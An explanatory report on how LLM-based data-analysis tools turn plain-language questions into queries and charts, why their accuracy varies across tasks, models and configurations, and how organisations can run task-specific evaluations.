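# Large language models in data-analysis tools for non-specialists: why they go untested and how to test them

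## How an LLM-based analysis tool turns a question into a chart

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in response. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing and program code, so the same program can draft a letter, summarise a report or write a database query. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

Software companies now build LLMs into the programs that organisations use to examine their data. The user types a question in ordinary language and gets back numbers, a chart or a written finding. "Analytic tool" below means such software. Many of its users are non-specialists, meaning people without training in programming or statistics. They may still know the business or subject better than anyone who built the tool.

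Tools that take questions in plain language are older than LLMs. *LLM-Assisted Visual Analytics* (Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier systems that ran on hand-written rules and handled only a limited set of instructions. Users often got stuck because they could not tell which questions would work. An LLM accepts almost any phrasing. In the first LLM-based research systems, the model wrote either Python code to draw the chart or a description of the chart in a specialised format such as Vega-Lite.

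The design is now common in commercial software. Microsoft sells it as Copilot in Power BI, its reporting program. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* describes a version for business teams, and Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* describes one that lets business users get answers without writing SQL, the standard database language. Google Cloud offers a "chat-with-your-data" feature in Looker, and the charting company Tableau has Tableau Agent. The makers document much the same sequence of steps, which resembles the scheme that *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses to sort 48 research systems: fetch the data, transform it, map it to a picture, and make sense of the picture.

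### From the typed question to the chart

In *LEXARA*, Palani and Setlur (2026) report a question that illustrates these steps. A data professional they were observing typed "Show me profit over time" into a commercial analytic tool. The data had fields for net revenue and cost but none for profit.

The user's question is a small part of what the model receives. Microsoft, which gives the most detailed public account, says that in Copilot the model also receives the earlier conversation in the session, Microsoft's instructions for that feature, and a description of the data, including table and column names. Copilot may also rewrite the question before sending it. Looker does this too, but Google Cloud notes that the rephrased question appears under the original, so the user can compare them. For a large database, Copilot sends only the columns that an automatic comparison of meaning identifies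 as relevant, so a column needed for the answer could be left out before the model produces anything.

Most of the data isn't sent to the model at this stage. The model works from labels, sometimes with samples of the contents. Tableau Agent, for instance, samples up to 1,000 distinct values from each text field, according to Tableau. Samples help because people and databases use different words for the same thing. In an example from Snowflake, a user asks about profit growth in the "USA" but the database has "United States of America", so a query for "USA" would find no rows.

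Labels don't make clear what a business term means, so toolmakers let someone who knows the data add definitions. In Looker, developers use a modelling language to specify how the organisation calculates "revenue" or "churn" (the rate at which customers leave). Databricks asks domain experts for table descriptions, plain-text notes and example queries. A one-line entry defining profit as net revenue minus cost would have been enough to define the term in the logged question.

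The model then produces its output, which is always text. It builds this text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to a probability that it computes from everything before it. In an analytic tool the text is usually a database query, program code or a chart specification, meaning a structured description of which field goes on which axis and whether to draw lines or bars. Researchers call the first of these text-to-SQL: turning a plain-language question into a query in SQL. For the profit question, the query might look like this (an invented example, since tools differ):

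```
SELECT year, SUM(net_revenue)
FROM sales
GROUP BY year
ORDER BY year
```

The query adds up net revenue for each year and lists the years in order. The model used net revenue, the nearest available column, to stand for "profit". It could equally have produced a query that subtracts cost, or a request for clarification.

In Looker, the model outputs only the fields, filters, sorting and row limits, and Looker composes the full query from definitions that people wrote earlier. This protects against some mistakes, such as joining two tables on the wrong column, but the model can still select the wrong field.

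Next, ordinary database software runs the query and does the addition correctly. Some tools also check the model's output around this point. Microsoft runs some generated code through a parser to make sure it is valid, and confirms that a chart can render before showing it, but it says Copilot does not validate whether the results are accurate. The query above would pass these checks because `net_revenue` is a real column and the chart renders. Databricks has a more thorough option in preview, called Inspect, in which the model writes smaller queries to test parts of its first one, such as the filter values, date ranges and joins.

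Finally, many tools call the model a second time to explain the result. Copilot can send the query's result back to the model and show the user the explanation with the chart. Databricks also generates a summary of the results automatically. If the query used the wrong column, even a clear and faithful summary of its results will repeat the mistake.

A tool may repeat this loop several times for one question. In the Databricks "Agent mode", the model drafts a research plan, runs a series of queries, revises the plan based on each result and delivers a report with charts and citations. Each round adds another chance of using the wrong column or filter.

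### Running code and reading directly

In all of this, ordinary software does the calculating. In some other features, such as the AI function in Google Sheets, the model reads the text or numbers and writes the answer itself. The user types a formula with an instruction and a range of cells, and the model returns text. Google suggests it for jobs like sorting customer messages into compliments and return requests, which no ordinary spreadsheet formula can do.

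When a model reads a column of figures and writes a total, the design doesn't guarantee that it added them. It can skip a row, get the total wrong or give a figure that appears nowhere in the data. The Sheets function also has access only to the range that the user supplies, so the model can't use data elsewhere in the spreadsheet. Microsoft tested a similar function in Excel, and its *COPILOT Function* advises users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and for looking up values in the workbook, and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM and XLOOKUP instead. The function never left preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft would switch it off on September 14.

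Tools that run code mostly avoid these errors. If the code refers to a column that doesn't exist, it fails with an error message, which is annoying but hard to miss. What remains is correct arithmetic on the wrong thing. Microsoft's *Use Copilot with semantic models* shows three cases from Power BI:

- A user asked for the profit percentage in the Australia sales region in 2023. Copilot returned the profit as an amount.
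- A user asked how many units the company sold in Australia. Copilot counted units for customers whose own country was Australia, instead of units in the Australian sales region.
- A user asked which country had the highest profit in 2024, then asked the same about 2023. Copilot first reported that there was no data for 2024, although there was. It then returned a result that filtered on the customers' birthdays instead of the date table.

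Microsoft attributes the first to the wording of the question and the second to how the data was organised. It says Copilot should have got the third right. The cause makes little difference to the person asking, because a chart with the wrong filter looks no worse than a correct one.

Users can't always tell which kind of tool they are using. ChatGPT accepts uploaded spreadsheets, and OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT writes and runs Python code "for some data-analysis tasks". It adds that a file may upload but still be too large or badly structured for complete analysis, and that ChatGPT may not extract exact values reliably from scanned tables. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide points users to a "View Analysis" option that opens the code. If that option is missing, the user has less reason to assume that any code ran.

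A code-running tool also relies on direct reading for its written explanation, because the model reads the query's result and writes about it. So the chart can be right while the sentence beside it has the wrong percentage. Hutchinson and colleagues noted in 2024 that LLMs may generate text that is fluent but not accurate to the underlying data. Models have improved a great deal since, but they still write this explanation without a calculation unless the builder adds one.

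### A correct calculation of the wrong quantity

In the logged case, the tool answered "Show me profit over time" with a chart of net revenue over time. The user said afterwards that "profit" could have meant revenue minus cost, or perhaps net sales, and that the model had guessed. Palani and Setlur call the mapping plausible. Participants in the study were generally happy for the model to guess that "sales" meant a column named `sales_amount`, and several also wanted to know which fields it had chosen.

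The study doesn't report the values in that user's data. Some invented figures show how much can hang on the guess:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net revenue | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Cost | 60 | 95 | +58% |
| Profit (net revenue minus cost) | 40 | 25 | −37.5% |

The chart shows a line rising by 20%, but if the user meant revenue minus cost, profit has fallen by more than a third. A manager using the chart to decide whether to expand would wrongly think that profit had risen.

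The query ran, the sums are right, and a summary stating that the figure "grew by 20%" would match the chart. The mistake is that the tool used the column `net_revenue` for "profit". To find it, someone has to know what "profit" should mean in this organisation and notice which column the tool used. An attentive user has a clue if the vertical axis reads "Net Revenue", but may have no clue if the chart is titled "Profit over time".

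The study logged 80 requests from 16 professionals, and Palani and Setlur judged that 19 of the requests contained wording that could plausibly refer to more than one field or concept in the data. This suggests that tools routinely have to make this kind of guess, though the sample is small and the figure counts ambiguous requests, not wrong answers.

### Who sets the tool up, and what each party can see

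Four parties contribute to the chart. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the LLM. The tool builder writes the instructions given to the model and the software that runs its output. The deploying organisation connects the tool to its data and gives people access, and the user asks the question. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, Google develops the Gemini models and also builds Looker, and a firm that makes a tool for its own staff is both builder and deployer.

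The model's developer may not see how people use it in these tools. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself for Copilot in Fabric, its data platform, and states that OpenAI has no access to customers' data. Tableau guarantees that the model retains neither the prompt nor the response when requests go through Tableau's own protective layer. These privacy rules are sensible, but they also mean that the developer can't find out from such use that its model is charting revenue when people ask for profit.

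The configuration is everything the tool builder sets around the model: the version, the instructions, the data supplied, the length limits, the tools the model may use, and the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each piece of text. The builder knows all of this, but doesn't know what a particular customer means by "profit" unless the customer writes it down.

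The deploying organisation does know that, or can ask its finance department, but it often can't see the configuration. Microsoft's customers cannot choose the model behind Copilot in Fabric, view or change the settings that govern its responses, or read responses that the filters removed. Snowflake's customers cannot pick a model directly, but their administrators can block particular models, and the service then uses the highest-ranked one that remains. Snowflake warns that "different models produce different results" and that its selection may change from time to time. Its documentation names models from Mistral and Meta as the default in one place and ranks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first in another, so a customer who reads it carefully could still be unsure which model wrote a given query.

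Sometimes the organisation deploying the tool chooses the model. Tableau tests and selects the model for its cloud product, but organisations using Tableau Server, which they run themselves, must connect their own model provider. Their choice affects the tool's accuracy, whether or not they realise it.

The user sees the answer and, in some tools, part of how it was produced. Databricks lists the source tables and can show the SQL. In Power BI, a user can add the chart to a report page and inspect its fields and filters. A list of fields probably helps a non-specialist more than a query in a language they don't read. Neither the fields nor the query shows how often the tool is right. Microsoft states that Copilot's output "contains no indication of reliability, accuracy, or trustworthiness", and leaves the checking to the user.

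### Fluency, reliability and testing

Fluency is how well formed and easy to read an answer is, whether or not it is correct, and users can judge it at a glance. They need more than one answer to judge a tool's reliability, which is how often it is correct on its task, including when someone asks the same question again.

Microsoft warns that two Copilot users who ask the same question about the same data can get different results, which is a nuisance when the question has one right answer, such as "What are the sales in August 2021?" But in some situations Copilot stores a question and its result for 48 hours and returns the stored result if the question is asked again. Someone who tries a question three times in an afternoon might therefore see three identical answers and wrongly conclude that the tool always gives that answer.

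Measuring reliability requires a set of questions with known answers. A benchmark is a fixed, public set of such questions that researchers and companies use to compare models. Palani and Setlur discuss Spider, a benchmark for text-to-SQL, and nvBench, a benchmark for charts. A task-specific evaluation measures how often a tool is right on the questions, data and settings it will be used with. Databricks calls the test questions that an organisation writes for its own data "benchmarks", but these belong to task-specific evaluation.

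A task-specific evaluation for the company with the sales table would include a test case made up of the question "Show me profit over time", the company's own data, and a reference answer (40, then 25) against which to score the output. It would run on the configuration that the staff use. A high benchmark score for the underlying model is not a substitute, because the benchmark contains neither the company's table nor its definition of profit. The evaluation gap is the difference between what somebody has tested and what they would have to test to justify using the tool this way.

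## How accuracy varies between analytic tasks and models

An organisation that hasn't tested models on its own questions can partly rely on overall results to choose one, because strong models beat weak ones on most analytic work, often by a wide margin. But in results from 2025 and 2026, some strong models failed at simple operations, and rankings changed from one kind of question to the next.

### Uneven scores within one model

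*NL2SciVis* (Mathai, Han and colleagues, 2026) split scientific charting into 15 basic operations in ParaView, a program for visualising three-dimensional data. The operations included cutting a slice through the data and reporting an average. In each trial, a model wrote Python code from a short written instruction. The trial passed if the code ran and the result had the right type of picture, data field and settings, or the right number where the task was to report one. Of the more than 14,000 trials, 1,800 made up the basic comparison, in which four models released in 2024 or 2025 each attempted every operation 30 times.

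| Kind of operation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up the picture | 95.7% | 68.1% | 55.7% | 48.1% |
| Adjusting its look | 92.5% | 90.8% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Reporting a number | 100.0% | 28.3% | 47.5% | 14.2% |
| All operations | 96.0% | 63.6% | 57.8% | 48.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 has the best result in the bottom row and is the right choice for most purposes. However, GPT-4o was better at drawing streamlines, which trace the flow through a field. It passed every trial, while Sonnet 4.5 passed 70%. GPT-4o also failed every trial on two operations that other models managed. The team tested only one wording per operation, on one synthetic dataset, so a score of 0% or 100% on a single operation might partly reflect the wording.

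Across all the trials, 92% of the failures were code that didn't run properly, which a user would notice. Only about 6% were code that ran but gave an incorrect result. Mathai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little ParaView code in training. The SQL used in business tools is far more common, so a larger share of the mistakes in those tools will probably be code that runs but gives an incorrect result.

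Accuracy at reading charts is similarly uneven. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, adapted a 53-question test designed for people and put each question to three models 120 times. Gemini 3 Flash got 93.7% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. All three beat the general public on most questions. But results on the scatterplot depended on the question. GPT-5.2 Pro identified the trend every time, compared with 52% of people. It read off a single value correctly in only 33% of attempts, compared with 85% for people. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% and 7% on the same two questions.

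The researchers then showed the models 2,855 charts with a known misleading feature, such as an inappropriate scale, along with 285 corrected charts, and asked for a list of anything misleading. All three did poorly, but Opus 4.5, which had scored lowest at reading charts, did best. On the corrected charts it reported 250 faults that weren't there, compared with 418 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 625 for Gemini 3 Flash, which is more than two per chart. Opus 4.5 may read charts better than its score suggests, because it tended to discuss every option instead of replying with one letter, and the scoring program could mark such an answer wrong even when it was right. The other two models, however, read charts very well and criticised them badly. A builder who has a model check its own charts is relying on its ability to criticise them.

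The accuracy of newer models is still uneven. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on public data tables with known patterns planted in them, so that a model couldn't answer from memory of the original data. Some questions were about faults in the data, such as a label that secretly stands for missing values. Others were about how a column affects an outcome, such as which column has an effect that rises to a peak and then falls, and where the peak is. The models could write and run Python.

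The six models tested scored within 10 points of each other on data faults, but their scores on effects spanned 53 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.8% on data faults and 71.9% on effects, Claude Fable 5 scored 85.5% and 45.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77.6% and 18.8%. A team that tested these models only on data faults would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

### The same model with different access

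Some organisations, for security reasons, don't let a model write code and allow it only to call fixed functions such as "average this column". K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, measured how this restriction affects accuracy. They built 100 such functions and 2,063 questions about 114 data files, then tested 15 open models with code and with function calls. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, scored 98.8% with code and 97.3% with function calls on easy questions. On hard questions, which often needed more than 15 calls, it scored 94.0% with code and 69.6% with function calls.

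The comparison somewhat favours code. K and colleagues had five models write code for every question, and kept only the questions where at least four gave a valid answer and all the valid answers agreed. This removed nearly half of the hard questions, presumably including many that code-writing models get wrong. The gap is still large enough that a model's score with code is a poor guide to its accuracy in a tool that doesn't allow code.

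The effect of letting a model run code also depends on the question. *Era by Eon* (2026) reports a September test on company data. On questions that needed computation, GPT-6 Astra got 24 runs right when its agent program (the software that lets a model work in steps) could run code, and 8 in a program that couldn't. On eight questions about knowledge hidden in company records, Claude Fable 5.1 got 15 of 24 runs right with code and 18 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

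Access to documents can matter even more than access to code. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, simulated the daily business of several invented companies to produce databases, memos and glossaries that fit together, and derived 256 analytic tasks from them. One task was to rank a bank's districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". The bank's codebook defines this as credits minus debits, leaving out loans and interest, and nothing in the table names would reveal that. It is the "profit" problem from the previous section in a more realistic setting. In November 2026 they reported these scores for Claude Opus 5.5:

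| What the model could use | All tasks | Music store | Logistics firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table definitions only | 54.6% | 15.5% | 82.5% |
| Table definitions and one retrieved document | 71.2% | 42.9% | 80.7% |
| Search tools, over several steps | 86.6% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| All files and a command line | 88.8% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

Being able to read the company's documents took the same model from nearly useless to very good for the music store, but made little difference for the logistics firm. Some of the remaining mismatches were differences in format, and when Zhang and colleagues allowed for these, the best agents matched the reference answers in up to 94% of runs.

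The best model also depends on the company whose data is being analyzed. With full file access, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 91.0% on the bank's tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, a difference within the margin of error. On tasks for a retail chain with over a thousand tables, DeepSeek scored 16 points lower than Opus.

Finding relevant evidence is a separate skill from answering questions about it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares how accurately six companies' flagship models answer questions from clean evidence and from evidence buried in other material. The models scored 83–89% on clean evidence and 68–81% on buried evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for last place on clean evidence but came second on buried evidence.

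### Repeatability and the size of errors

An average can also hide how much a tool's answers vary when someone repeats the same task. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which some producers shipped low-quality goods. No column recorded quality, so the model had to use later falls in orders and sales to work out which combinations of supplier and product were to blame. The score, from 0 to 1, was the overlap between the model's list and the true list. They ran each of 15 configurations, from eight model families, five times under each of four conditions, for 300 runs in all.

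The mean score was 0.36. To combine quality with repeatability, they multiplied each configuration's mean score by a discount for instability:

```
Business utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)
```

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread) divided by their mean. A configuration that scores 0.8 every time has an adjusted score of 0.8, while one that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a CV of 0.25 and an adjusted score of about 0.41.

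The discount for inconsistency changes the ranking. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.2 had a higher mean score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.65 to 0.50), but Gemini had a higher utility (0.35 to 0.28) because its results were more consistent. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting led on both measures, with a mean of 0.87 and a utility of 0.70.

The exact penalty is debatable. Its two constants come from research on how people feel about losing money, and Łabędzki and colleagues don't claim that managers weigh unstable software in the same way. Five runs per condition also give only a rough estimate of spread. Reporting the mean and the spread side by side is more useful, and lets each organisation decide how much instability to accept.

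Errors also differ in size, which a percentage of correct answers doesn't measure. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) reused a 2016 competition in which statisticians wrote a single program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 partly simulated datasets. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the original instructions 20 times and ran the programs it wrote.

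Three of the model's 20 programs didn't run. Eight used an existing software package for the main method and came close to the better human entries, although their margins of error missed the true value too often. For the other nine, the model coded a different method from scratch, and these did particularly badly. Perrett and colleagues measured error in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which 0.8 counts as a large effect. The five worst of these nine had typical errors ranging from about 3 to 219 billion. The average over all 17 working programs is about 19 billion, which isn't close to the error of any of them.

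This comparison is a bit unfair, because the human teams could refine their work before entering, while the model's programs were first attempts, and anyone would reject an estimate that is off by billions. The program with an error of 3 is more worrying than the absurd ones, since its output could pass for a surprising finding. Someone using an analytic tool normally sees the result of only one program and can't tell which of the 20 they got.

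### How errors compound

Most analyses take several steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Suppose a tool has to choose a column, set a filter, join two tables, add up the values and write a summary. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, this falls to about 60%. For the five-step analysis to be right 95% of the time, each step has to be right about 99% of the time.

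The InData results fit this pattern. If a hard question takes 15 independent steps, gpt-oss-120b's 69.6% accuracy corresponds to getting each step right 97.6% of the time. An error rate of only 2.4% per step would therefore be enough to make the model fail about 30% of hard questions.

Errors are independent if an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. In real analyses they often aren't, because they share causes. A model that takes "profit" to mean net revenue will choose the wrong column, calculate the wrong growth rate and write the wrong summary. When errors cluster like this, more analyses are free of errors for the same accuracy per step. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right can be anywhere from 75%, when no two errors occur in the same analysis, to 95%, when they always occur together. The 77% figure, which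 assumes independence, is therefore near the pessimistic end of the range.

Zhang and colleagues found that stronger models recover from SQL errors and still answer correctly, so a wrong step doesn't always mean a wrong answer. But recovery works best when the mistake produces an error message, and choosing the wrong column usually doesn't produce one.

On the other hand, the 95% may be too high. A builder who tests each step separately will probably give it clean input, but in use each step gets whatever the previous one produced. It's safer to measure accuracy over the whole path from question to answer than to multiply the accuracy rates of the separate steps.

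Errors also cluster on particular questions. In *Era by Eon*, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct in 18 of 24 runs. It got six of the eight questions right all three times and the other two wrong all three times. Its 75% overall accuracy was therefore not its chance of getting any particular question right, and asking again would not have exposed the failures.

Asking a different model helps less than one might hope because models tend to fail on the same tasks. *DataSpace* (August 2026) tested six models on a benchmark of 410 tasks. Grok 4.5 scored highest, at 66.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%. Given the six models' scores, all of them would be expected to fail on fewer than nine tasks if their errors were unrelated, but they all failed on 76.

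### A general model against specialised tools

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that a general model can be a good choice for a specialised job, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. The study compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the privacy policies of ten popular apps with six tools that researchers had built for analysing such policies before LLMs were widely used.

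One task was to check whether a policy makes the disclosures required by Article 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The specialised tool AutoCompliance had an F1 score of 48%, while GPT-5.2 scored 94% with a minimal prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. An F1 score is high only if a tool finds most of the true items and reports few false ones. The models also did better overall at summarising data practices across policies, although the specialised tool made fewer false reports on that task.

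This is strong evidence that general ability carries over to specialised work, and a team shouldn't assume that a purpose-built tool is more accurate. But when GPT-5.2 was tested in the same study on finding contradictions within a policy, it flagged 44 with a minimal prompt, and only 4 were real. The two specialised tools found no real ones, so GPT-5.2 still did better, but a user would have had to discard ten of every eleven warnings. On a more detailed GDPR check, GPT-5.2 with the minimal prompt did worse than the specialised tool.

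The same model, with the same style of prompt and the same ten documents, was excellent at one task and mostly wrong at another. Aryal and colleagues could detect this difference because they ran a task-specific evaluation, working out the correct GDPR answers by hand and checking the reported contradictions themselves.

### Will better models make testing unnecessary?

Models are improving so quickly that these differences may not matter for long. In an earlier round of the chart-reading test, GPT-4 got none of the three pie-chart questions right in any attempt, and GPT-5.2 Pro got all three right every time. In the supply-chain study, the mean score at the highest reasoning setting rose from 0.65 with GPT-5.2 to 0.87 with GPT-5.4. One could argue that, if this continues, models will soon be so accurate that a test costs more than the errors it would find.

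Arguably, few teams still need to spend a week testing whether a current model can do tasks such as finding the tallest bar in a chart. Better models can also do some of the work that people used to do for them. Opus 5.5, for example, found most of the missing definitions in SynthCorp by searching the company's documents.

It could do that because the documents existed and it had access to them. If nobody has written down what "profit" means, a more capable model can make a better guess or ask the user, but it can't look up the answer. A team can test whether the model asks or guesses.

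People also give better models harder work. *FrontierFinance* (August 2026) reports that recent models have largely saturated the older, narrower finance benchmarks, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. On the paper's own tasks, which involve writing full investment research reports, Kimi K3 scored 46.4%, nearly as high as the best models. A manager who trusts a tool with monthly sales totals will eventually ask it why sales fell, and its accuracy on totals is weak evidence that it can answer that correctly.

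Accuracy also depends on which model the tool uses. The best available model may be too slow or expensive to answer every query, and users whose tool runs a weaker one don't benefit from progress at the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.9% on SleuthBench's questions about effects, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the same version number, scored 34.4%.

Even much-improved models make errors. If a department asks 200 questions a week, a tool that is right 98% of the time will still give it about four wrong answers a week, and the department can't know that the figure is 98% unless somebody has measured it. As models improve, a team can include fewer test questions on arithmetic and simple lookups, and more on its own definitions, its messiest data and the areas where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

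## How model settings and prompts change the result

Each score in the previous section is for a model in one particular configuration. Changing the instructions or the number of pages the same model receives can make the tool noticeably better or worse.

Much of the best evidence on how settings and prompts change results comes from text labelling, in which a model sorts texts into categories. A data-analysis tool does this when someone asks how many customer messages are complaints, or whether one region complains more than another. Social scientists also use models to label text, and they often have human labels to check the models against.

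### How labelling errors become wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt (the text given to the model) leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", even when it is unintentional. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each one with human labels and again with the models' labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

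GPT-4o did best, with an error rate of 31%, averaged over two groups of hypotheses. Where the human labels showed no statistically significant difference (a difference larger than chance would normally produce), GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Models with about a billion parameters (the numbers set during training, and the usual measure of a model's size) had an error rate of 50%, hardly better than the 53% from labels assigned at random.

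Accurate labels don't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some configurations had an F1 score of 93% but still had an error rate of 50%. This can happen when labelling errors are more common in one group than another. Suppose a company has 1,000 messages from each of two regions, and each region has 100 complaints. The model labels the first region perfectly. In the second, where customers often write "no problem at all", it mistakes 60 friendly messages for complaints. It has labelled 97% of all the messages correctly, but the chart shows 60% more complaints in the second region. Nobody could spot the mistake from the chart alone, but someone who read 20 of the supposed complaints from that region probably would, since more than a third of them are friendly.

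The 31% figure comes from hypotheses that Baumann and colleagues generated themselves, about half of them by splitting the texts on a keyword, so it doesn't mean that a third of the findings in the original 21 studies are wrong. Some of the errors are also small shifts across the conventional significance threshold. And the models are old by now. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which replicated 14 political science papers with 13 models, recent models agreed with trained people about as often as the people agreed with each other. The error rate with today's best models is therefore probably lower than 31%, though agreement on individual labels doesn't show how often the conclusions would be right.

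Baumann and colleagues also checked how easily someone could get a wrong result on purpose. By choosing among the models and prompts, a person could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. The same thing can happen unintentionally in an analytic tool if a manager keeps rewording a question until the chart shows the growth they expected.

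### What reduces the risk

The team compared 21 remedies. The simplest was to discard the model's labels and analyse only the human ones. With 1,000 texts labelled by people, this gave an error rate of about 20%, lower than any method that used a model. Using only 100 human labels still produced fewer false differences than using the model's labels, though such a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Adding the human labels to the model's labels without statistical correction left the rate of false differences at 30–38%.

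Model labels were useful when only a few human labels were available. Choosing the model that best matched a human-labelled sample lowered the error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. A company that wants to know its complaint rate might do better to have somebody read a few hundred random messages than to run an untested tool on all of them. If it still wants to use the tool, it can test the tool on those same messages.

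Fixing the configuration in advance helps prevent people from choosing the answer they like. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their settings and then run the analysis on a model released later. In a trial, six of the seven configurations that had produced the manipulated result on an existing model failed to produce it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Few businesses will wait for a new model, but anyone can write down the question and the definitions before looking at the chart.

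### Model version and size

The builder's choice of model determines what the tool can do, and a user usually can't tell from an answer that the model was a poor choice, because weaker models also write smoothly. Suppliers also change and withdraw models. A user might notice a change of version if the same question about the same data suddenly gives a different number. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that an organisation may be unable to reproduce its own earlier labels once a supplier has retired the model that produced them. This is also one reason to retest after updates.

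Choosing the largest model does not guarantee the best results. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested size as a guide to choosing a model, along with several other popular rules of thumb. They ran six freely downloadable models on four political labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a news article is positive about the US economy, and compared the results with human labels. GPT-OSS, the smallest of the six at 20 billion parameters, tied with Qwen 3 for the best average. Both had better averages than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which have at least 70 billion parameters, though a different model did best on each task.

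They also compared sizes within model families. In the DeepSeek R1 family, accuracy peaked at 8 billion parameters and fell sharply at the next sizes up. The developer had built the 8-billion version on a Llama model and those larger ones on Qwen models, but the model names on Ollama, the software the team used to run them, don't show this.

Model size still affects the error rate over a wide enough range. In the Baumann study, the error rate for Llama models fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion, and then only to 32% at 70 billion. A builder on a tight budget should avoid the smallest models. Among larger models, a quick comparison on the tool's own task is more informative than the parameter count.

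### Instructions and examples

The instructions tell the model what to do and what the terms mean. Advice on writing them is common. The "quick wins" in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) include giving the model a role ("You are an educational expert"), telling it to reason step by step on complex tasks, and including a few labelled examples.

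McLaren and colleagues tested all three. Across their six models, the average effect of assigning a role was close to zero, and so was the effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning. Examples raised the average F1 score of DeepSeek R1 by about 5 points, but lowered GPT-OSS by 4 and Qwen 3 by 3, the two models that had done best without them. Some of the effects on single tasks were much larger:

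| Model and task | Change to the prompt | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, how distant climate impacts sound | Added examples | 39% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1, how distant climate impacts sound | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | 57% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, how distant climate impacts sound | Assigned an expert role | 57% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1, tone of economic news | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 47% |

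These are among the largest differences in the study, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the team ran each configuration only once, the models' answers vary somewhat at random, and the last step of the climate task uses only about 45 sentences. The broader finding that none of these techniques helps reliably is more secure, because it draws on all six models and all four tasks. It may not apply in detail to the best commercial models, which the study didn't include. Many of those already reason before answering, so telling them to do so is probably redundant.

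*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) puts more weight on prompts, arguing that label quality depends on prompt design, especially on how much context the prompt contains. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a prompt can matter a great deal for a particular model and task, as the table shows, while a technique that works for one pair fails for another. McLaren and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with plain instructions first, then adding examples to the prompt for the best one, and trying different prompt styles only if the results still aren't good enough. Someone who rewrites a prompt many times should set aside some labelled texts for a final check, because the later versions may fit only the texts used for tuning.

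Researchers at Caltech found that models labelled data more accurately when their own explanation of a concept, such as toxicity, was close to the dataset's official definition. They also found that prompting doesn't reliably fix a model's mistakes. However, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that clarifying vague labelling rules reduced disagreement, both among people and among sufficiently capable models. A clearer definition may help most when the original was vague enough to confuse people too.

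When a prompt doesn't define a category, the labels can look consistent but mean something other than what the user intended. Poor examples can also cause errors. If every sample complaint in the prompt is about late delivery, the model may overlook complaints about price. Users can catch some of these errors if the tool shows each text beside its label. They can also use the Caltech method and ask the tool what it counts as a complaint before asking how many there are.

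### How much the model sees, and in what form

Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and builders often set a lower limit to save time and money. If a document is longer, the tool may cut off the rest. The output still looks like a judgement on the whole document. Users can't see the cut unless the tool displays a warning, but they can test for it by asking about something that appears only on the last page.

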